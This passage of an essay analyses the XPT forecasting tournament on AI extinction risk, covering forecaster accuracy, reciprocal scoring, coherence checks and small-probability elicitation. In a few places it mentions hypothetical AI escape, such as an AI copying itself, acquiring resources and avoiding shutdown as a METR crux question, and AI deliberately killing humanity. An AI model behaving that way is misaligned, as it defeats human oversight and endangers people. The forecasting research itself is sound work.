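Noise in the accuracy scores makes a relationship even harder to find. There were only 38 questions, most participants did not answer all of them, and several questions depended on the same trends. If lasting skill explained 30% of the variation in people's scores and luck explained the rest, a correlation of 0.35 between skill and risk forecasts would shrink to 0.35 × √0.3, or about 0.19, when measured between scores and risk forecasts.

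But the result makes a strong relationship unlikely. Suppose the participants' risk forecasts have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the correlation measured among 169 people is zero, the true correlation is probably between -0.15 and 0.15, or between about -0.27 and 0.27 after correcting for the noise just described. Someone one standard deviation more skilled than average would then give a risk forecast that differed from the average by a factor of at most 10^0.27, or 1.9. That is much smaller than the eightfold difference between superforecasters and AI experts. On these assumptions, differences in forecasting skill can't explain that gap.

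Everyone in the study was either an expert or a proven forecaster, so it covered a fairly narrow range of ability. Including weaker forecasters might have revealed a relationship between accuracy and views on AI catastrophe, although the public's answers do not suggest one. The public were far less accurate than either group, yet their first forecast of extinction from AI, 2%, was between the two groups' forecasts.

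Other successful forecasters have put the risk from AI higher than the tournament's superforecasters did. A commenter on the institute's announcement looked at the forecasters whom Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, had singled out after his 2023 contest. They included the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus community and, more tentatively, Peter Wildeford, all of whom gave estimates above the average superforecaster's. Metaculus, for example, gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 1.9% chance, according to Hadshar. The commenter warned that this was a tiny sample of people who move in the same circles, and that he might have noticed them because he shared their views.

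### The misses on AI progress

The two groups' records did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' forecast divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
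| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The four results were far from independent, because language models were improving at all of these tasks at once. If that single trend decided all four, they would count as about one result, and the strongest of them gives a factor of just under 4. The evidence therefore favours the experts' view of AI progress by between about 4 to 1 and 65 to 1. A person who had trusted both groups equally on this subject should now give the experts' view a probability between about 79% and 98%.

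This only compares the two groups with each other, and neither did well. If the results were independent, someone who had given each one a 50% chance would beat the experts by about 31 to 1.

The results of the four tests may also reflect the error that Lerch and colleagues described, in which a person who always predicts something extreme looks good when judged only on extreme outcomes. Progress was fast on all four, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have done well. The questions about climate technology are a useful check because progress there was slow. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters, but the result was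 0.01 million.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or specialists may generally be optimistic about the technology they study. The climate results are therefore a reason to put the evidence nearer to 4 than to 65, though they don't cancel the AI experts' success, because different people answered as experts in the two fields.

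### From faster progress to catastrophe

People who are worried about AI can argue that the superforecasters' 0.38% came from a picture of AI that has turned out to be wrong. Others can reply that winning a mathematics medal does not show that a system has any tendency to kill people. After the tournament, the organisers asked questions that help measure how much the speed of progress matters. They asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. They also asked about "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output is at least 15% above its previous peak.

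| Median forecast of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| If transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

(The first row differs from the earlier medians because it covers only the people who answered the later survey, 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts.)

If the superforecasters were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their forecast of extinction would rise from 0.225% to 1%, which is still only half of the experts' unconditional forecast. This may overstate the rise, because the later questions did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction. So even if the superforecasters are wrong about the speed of progress, that explains only part of the gap.

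The worried side can reasonably reply that "AGI by 2070" is a weak assumption if AGI comes much sooner, because an earlier arrival leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Extra time made a large difference to the superforecasters' estimates. Their median rose from 1% to 3% when the organisers moved the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 but still assumed AGI by 2070.

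The project with 22 participants also suggests that the disagreement is partly about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The two groups were also fairly close on the chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Catastrophe here included extinction as well as cases in which AI halved the population and badly damaged human wellbeing. If the sceptics mainly think that the danger is a long way off, evidence of faster progress should make them more worried about this century.

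Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend partly on what forecasters expect to happen between the arrival of powerful AI and a disaster, and the tournament's participants disagreed about that too. AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% before 2100, while superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%. Their forecasts of AI's capabilities were fairly close by comparison. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement about near-term AI than about its risks.

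We can therefore trust the experts considerably more on AI progress without accepting their 3% forecast. A superforecaster who has been surprised four times should probably raise her forecast, but she can't work out by how much from the test results, because none of them was about whether people can keep control of the systems they build.

### What the 2030 questions can settle

Other questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. Some concern AI, such as US spending on computer research and how many people in rich countries have jobs. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99/91).

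The forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 will also resolve, but if there is no catastrophe, that outcome will have been only 1.003 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast of 0.01% as under the experts' 0.35%.

The worried and sceptical participants in the later project looked for better questions, about events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. Even the best question was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap between them. One candidate was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened, their forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

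The Forecasting Research Institute will also be able to check whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks. The additional questions should make each person's accuracy score more reliable, which would make a real relationship easier to detect. But the tournament will still have at most 169 participants, so correlations below about 0.15 will remain impossible to tell from zero.

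## Can a forecast be graded without waiting for the outcome?

Even if many more questions resolve, the extinction forecasts will remain ungraded. Researchers have therefore looked for things they can check sooner, such as how well people predict each other's forecasts and whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. These checks can expose lazy or contradictory forecasts and help two sides find out what they disagree about. So far, none of them shows whether a forecast of 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth.

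### Why ordinary rewards fail

A forecast of 0% on an extinction question gets the best possible score whenever anyone survives to score it. Prediction markets have the same problem. A contract that paid $1 if humanity went extinct by 2100 would be worthless even to a buyer who thought extinction was certain, because nobody could ever collect. We could therefore learn nothing about the risk from its price.

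Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the worry that superforecasters give lower numbers for extinction because nobody can be paid, congratulated or given a trophy if the world ends. MichaelDickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask*, quotes a forecaster called Linch who had similar doubts about Metaculus. Linch said that people had no incentive to do well on its extinction questions, and that some had joked about betting low because they wouldn't be scored if everyone was dead.

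Betting works slightly better if the sceptic pays first. Suppose he gives a worried friend $100 today, and she or her heirs must repay him in 2100 if humanity still exists. Leaving interest aside, a person who gives extinction a probability p breaks even at a repayment of 100/(1 − p) dollars, which is $100.38 at 0.38% and $103.09 at 3%. The $2.71 difference is negligible next to more than 70 years of interest and the risk that the heirs won't pay. Such a bet makes sense only for someone who thinks extinction is likely and expects it soon.

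The XPT's organisers knew about this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, they offered most of the prize money for other things, such as guessing what other participants would forecast.

### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed this method for questions that nobody can resolve. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and split them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on the squared difference between her forecast and the other group's median. The prizes don't depend on the outcome, so the organisers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

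The hope is that people will aim for the truth because they expect the others to aim for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. Other answers can also be Schelling points. Karger and colleagues imagine three people asked how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. They win a large prize only if all three give the same answer, so if two of them are going to say zero, the third should too.

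The lazy answers stop working if one of the three always does the careful work and the others know it, because they can then match her only by doing the work too. This argument also assumes that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters worked on the same questions for four months, and their median forecasts of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight. A person trying to win the prize would have to predict the median of whichever group the organisers chose as the panel, which would be about 0.38% for superforecasters and about 3% for AI experts.

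Karger and colleagues also describe a forecaster who wants both to be right and to win the prize. If these matter to her with weights α and π, her best report is:

report = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

When forecasters have independent and unbiased evidence, each one's estimate of the truth is also her best guess at the others' average, so she reports what she believes. But suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 10% and expects the others to say 3%. If winning a prize for matching their average matters four times as much to her as being accurate, she will report (10 + 4 × 3)/5 = 4.4%.

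Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting only people with strong records, because forecasters then have less reason to expect the others to be biased. They also recommend large teams, so that nobody feels she must ignore something only she has read. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organisers can discourage laziness by making people contribute to a visible discussion, and can keep the teams anonymous so that friends don't agree on their answers in advance.

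### How well it worked

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon resolve. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India. Some people could win $100 for being among the five most accurate. Others could win $100 for being among the five closest to a panel of superforecasters. The rest entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

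| Group | Error of best estimates | Error including stated ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for predicting superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

(These are medians, in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. The lottery group's own median is below zero because a few people with very large errors raised its mean.)

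For best estimates, there was no detectable difference between the two prizes (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the lottery group. When Karger and colleagues included the ranges that people gave around their best estimates, the prize for accuracy worked slightly better (p = 0.03). So people seem to make an effort when their reward depends on other people's forecasts. But these were easy conditions for the method. Everyone got a link to past data for each question and the outcomes were less than four weeks away, so good evidence was available and anyone who looked at it would move towards the same answer.

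Karger and colleagues had already used the method on Covid-19 policy in August 2020. Two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of the disease in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change those numbers. Nobody can ever check most of these estimates, because they concern policies that the government did not adopt. Forecasters earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median.

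The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Together, they expected the largest benefit from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year.

Their forecasts of the total were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The error for 2020 was more than twice the largest effect they expected from any policy. They may still have ranked the policies correctly, since someone can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know that masks help more than closing universities. But both teams had read the same epidemiological models and the same news,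 so their close agreement did not rule out a large shared error.

Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research, with mixed results. The forecasters had put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a study of European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings did little. They had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, although several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked better than other measures. Karger and colleagues think this difference may be partly because the order defined in their question was stricter than most of the real American ones.

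In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their answers had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. That is a small distortion for Covid-19 deaths, but it could be larger on a question where a forecaster expects to disagree with nearly everyone.

### Who predicts other people best?

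The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues reported in their paper on the tournament that people who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

People who think a risk is low may predict others' forecasts more accurately simply because people assume that others think as they do, and most forecasts are low. Suppose the median forecast is 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and expects others to agree will miss the median by half a percentage point, while someone who puts it at 20% and expects the same will miss by 19 points. The first will look like the better judge of other people even if the true probability is 20%.

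There is some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions, so the result could still partly reflect skill. But if skilled forecasters saw less risk, we would expect those who were more accurate on the XPT's 38 resolved questions to give lower forecasts of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and forecasts of risk.

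### Published medians as anchors

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reciprocal scoring works only if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to predict each other. They doubt that effort helps much with AI extinction, because there is so little evidence. Forecasters in a future tournament could also predict each other without much effort by starting from the XPT's published medians and adjusting them slightly for recent news. Their answers might then be closer together than in 2022 even if nobody had learned anything about the risk.

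Karger and colleagues defended the method before the XPT took place, so they did not have to consider how its published results might anchor later forecasts. Their formula shows how strong that effect could be. The woman who believed 10% but reported 4.4% was responding to this kind of anchor. Organisers could weaken it by asking about dates and death tolls for which nobody has published a median, though forecasters could still estimate one roughly from the published medians.

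Narayanan and Kapoor add that reciprocal scoring doesn't solve the problem of rare events. This is true if the prize depends on the squared gap between probabilities. Suppose the other group's median is 0.001% and a forecaster says 0.1%, which is 100 times as high. The squared gap is about 0.000001, so if the prize were $1,000 multiplied by one minus the squared gap, she would lose about a tenth of a cent.

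Organisers could fix this part by basing the prize on the ratio between the two forecasts, since the target is another probability rather than an outcome of 0 or 1. A forecast that is 100 times too high would then get the same penalty whether it is 0.1% or 10%. That would make people predict the other group's tiny probabilities carefully, but the other group could still be wrong.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

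Coherence is another check, and it needs no other forecasters. Suppose a sceptic says that the chance of human extinction from AI is one in a million. He gives a 1% chance to a warning event, in which attackers use AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. He says that if this happened, he would raise his forecast of extinction to one in a thousand.

Let X be extinction and E the attack on the grid. Extinction can happen with or without the attack, so its total probability must be at least as large as the probability that both happen:

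P(X) ≥ P(E) × P(X given E)

Dividing by P(E) gives a limit on how far the warning can raise his forecast:

P(X given E) ≤ P(X) / P(E) = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

He put the risk after the attack at one in a thousand, but the highest figure consistent with his other answers is one in ten thousand. His answers imply a total risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his stated forecast.

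If there is a 1% chance that the attack will show him that his whole picture of AI was wrong, he should already have allowed for it, so he can't use that possibility to defend his forecasts. A more worried person doesn't have this problem if she says 10% overall, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would move to 10.2% after it. Her forecast without the attack would have to be (0.10 − 0.8 × 0.102)/0.2, or 9.2%, which is reasonable.

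Someone whose forecasts of extinction are incoherent can lose money on them today, before anyone knows whether the forecasts are wrong. MichaelDickens describes a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, even though this is only one way the broader event could happen. Suppose a single person held both views and would trade at those prices. We could sell her a $1 ticket on the narrower event for 10 cents and buy a $1 ticket on the broader event from her for 5 cents. We would gain 5 cents immediately and couldn't lose it later, because if the narrower event happened, the $1 she owed us would cancel the $1 we owed her.

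We can't conclude that any particular expert was that careless. If different people answered the two questions, each person could have been coherent, and the different wording could have affected the groups' answers. MichaelDickens thinks the respondents weren't considering the questions carefully. He also points out that they expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to be able to automate all human labour until 2116.

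Some forecasts that seem contradictory turn out to be consistent. MichaelDickens compared two forecasts on Metaculus that he thought seemed to contradict each other, one giving human extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance and the other implying a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. A commenter replied that they were about different events. A fall of more than 95% could still leave up to 400 million survivors. By the time of the reply, the forecasts were 0.5% for extinction and 3.5% for the collapse, which are coherent if about one in seven such collapses ends in extinction.

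Some evidence suggests that coherent people are more accurate forecasters. The short tests that Merkle and colleagues used to find good forecasters included a coherence test by Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein. Something similar may be true of AI systems, because when researchers trained a small language model to forecast events from the news, its long-range forecasts also became much more consistent. But none of this shows that coherent forecasters are more accurate about extinction, since researchers can measure accuracy only on questions that resolve.

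A person also can't use coherence to decide which of his numbers to change. The sceptic could raise his forecast of extinction to one in 100,000, lower his forecast of the attack to 0.1%, or decide that the attack would alarm him less than he thought. Any of these changes would make him coherent, but they would leave him with quite different views.

### Questions that would change people's minds

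The sceptic's statement about the power grid is useful, even though his numbers are inconsistent, because he names an event that would change his mind. If both sides of a dispute can find such events that could happen in the next few years, they may learn something before 2100.

The XPT was not very good at this. Morris (2023) notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions.

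The institute later tried to find better questions by building conditional trees, which start with an event that could happen soon and show what would become more likely after each possible outcome. Interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then said how the answers would change their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100.

One could measure how informative a question is by the average squared change in a person's forecast when she learns the answer. This average is also how much she expects the answer to improve her Brier score. The table shows two invented questions for someone who gives extinction a 1% chance.

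| | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.000025 |
| Question B | 1% | 50% | 0.505% | 0.0024 |

Question B is nearly 100 times as informative on this measure, because a "yes" would change her mind completely. But she thinks a "no" is 99% likely, and she would learn about as much from it as from a "no" to Question A. A list of the most informative questions may therefore contain many that will probably resolve without changing anyone's mind much.

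The institute found that its questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). However, only eight people made these forecasts, and the institute's questions may still be only slightly informative if the platforms' questions were barely informative. The result also depends on people knowing how future events would change their forecasts. Researchers could test this by recording what each person says now and comparing it with her forecast after the answer is known. Morris says the institute wanted to ask XPT participants for new long-range forecasts once the 2024 questions had resolved, which would be a similar test.

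### Bringing opponents together

Morris also describes the institute's plans for adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side has to show that it understands an argument before answering it, for example by stating the other side's view so well that a reader couldn't tell who held it. They also have to agree in advance which near-term events would change their forecasts.

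The institute's project with 22 worried and sceptical participants used this approach, but learning the answer to even its best near-term question was expected to close only about 4% of the gap between the two groups.

The rule that limited the sceptic's forecast helps explain why. The sceptics in that project gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 0.1% chance. An event they thought was 50% likely could at most double this to 0.2%. Only an event they thought had a 0.4% chance or less (0.1/25) could raise their forecast to the worried group's 25%.

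Expected events can't change the worried group's forecast very much either. The group gave catastrophe a 25% chance and no catastrophe a 75% chance. If they thought some reassuring event was 90% likely, it could raise the chance of no catastrophe to at most 0.75/0.9, or 83%, leaving at least a 17% chance of catastrophe. The two groups' forecasts can come close together only if something happens that at least one group considered quite unlikely.

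For the sceptics, one such event was METR concluding that an AI could escape human control. They gave this a 1% chance, and it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. For their numbers to be coherent, the forecast must fall slightly if METR does not reach that conclusion, which they thought 99% likely. It would fall to (0.001 − 0.01 × 0.01)/0.99, or 0.091%.

A worried person would expect the answer to the same question to raise the sceptics' forecast on average. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that METR will reach this conclusion, she expects their forecast to average 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.091%, or about 0.36%, once the answer is known. The sceptics expect it to stay at 0.1% on average. Each side can honestly believe that the evidence will move the other towards its own view, so both have a reason to agree on such questions even if they expect to learn little themselves.

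### Asking about very small probabilities

These methods all assume that people mean the small numbers they give. Morris notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when someone asks them to think about it. A forecaster who has never thought about the difference between 0.001% and 0.000001% may choose between them almost at random. The XPT follow-up surveys showed how far a new answer format can shift such numbers.

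Some supporters of the precautionary principle conclude from this that we should be much more careful about new technology. If forecasters can't tell these two probabilities apart, they argue, we should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, thought forecasters were more likely to overestimate such small chances. People rarely think about chances as small as one in 100 million, so they may say 0.001% for anything that seems almost impossible. Medians would then be too high even if a few people gave numbers that were far too low.

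Pinsent suggested several ways to get better answers. Forecasters could say "one in 50,000" instead of 0.002%, or first choose a broad range, such as one in 100 to one in 1,000, and then narrow it. The organisers could also show forecasters what their answers imply. Someone who gives extinction from all biological causes a 1% chance and extinction from natural pandemics 0.8% is attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and may want to change one of those numbers after seeing this.

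Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, suspected that many XPT participants had not been thinking about extinction as the tournament defined it. The definition was fewer than 5,000 survivors, which means that more than 99.9999% of a world population of 8 billion have died. Grilo thought people might be imagining a loss of 99% to 99.99%, and he proposed asking about the stages in between.

Splitting the question this way could change the answers a lot. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction (0.38/2.13). Falling from 8 billion people to 8,000 takes six tenfold reductions. If a catastrophe has the same chance of getting through each stage, that chance must be about 75%, because 0.75⁶ is about 0.18. Someone who thought 50% was more reasonable for each stage would expect 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of catastrophes to end in extinction, and her forecast of extinction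 would be about 0.03% instead of 0.38%.

But the lower answer is not necessarily the better one. People often give middling probabilities to each stage without asking how the stages are connected, and multiplying six such numbers always gives a small result. An AI system that had deliberately killed 99% of humanity might be very likely to kill the rest, while an accident that had killed as many might already be over. Someone answering stage by stage would have to keep revising her view of which kind of catastrophe was happening.

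To find out which way of asking works best, researchers need events with known small probabilities. Morris proposes two tests for top forecasters. One checks whether their judgements of very unlikely events contradict each other. The other uses simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true chances. For example, they could run a computer game millions of times and find that a disaster happens once in 10,000 games. They could then have people study the rules and see which way of asking brings their estimates closest to that figure. A good result would show that people can express very small probabilities, but not that they know how AI might cause a disaster. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as upcoming work.
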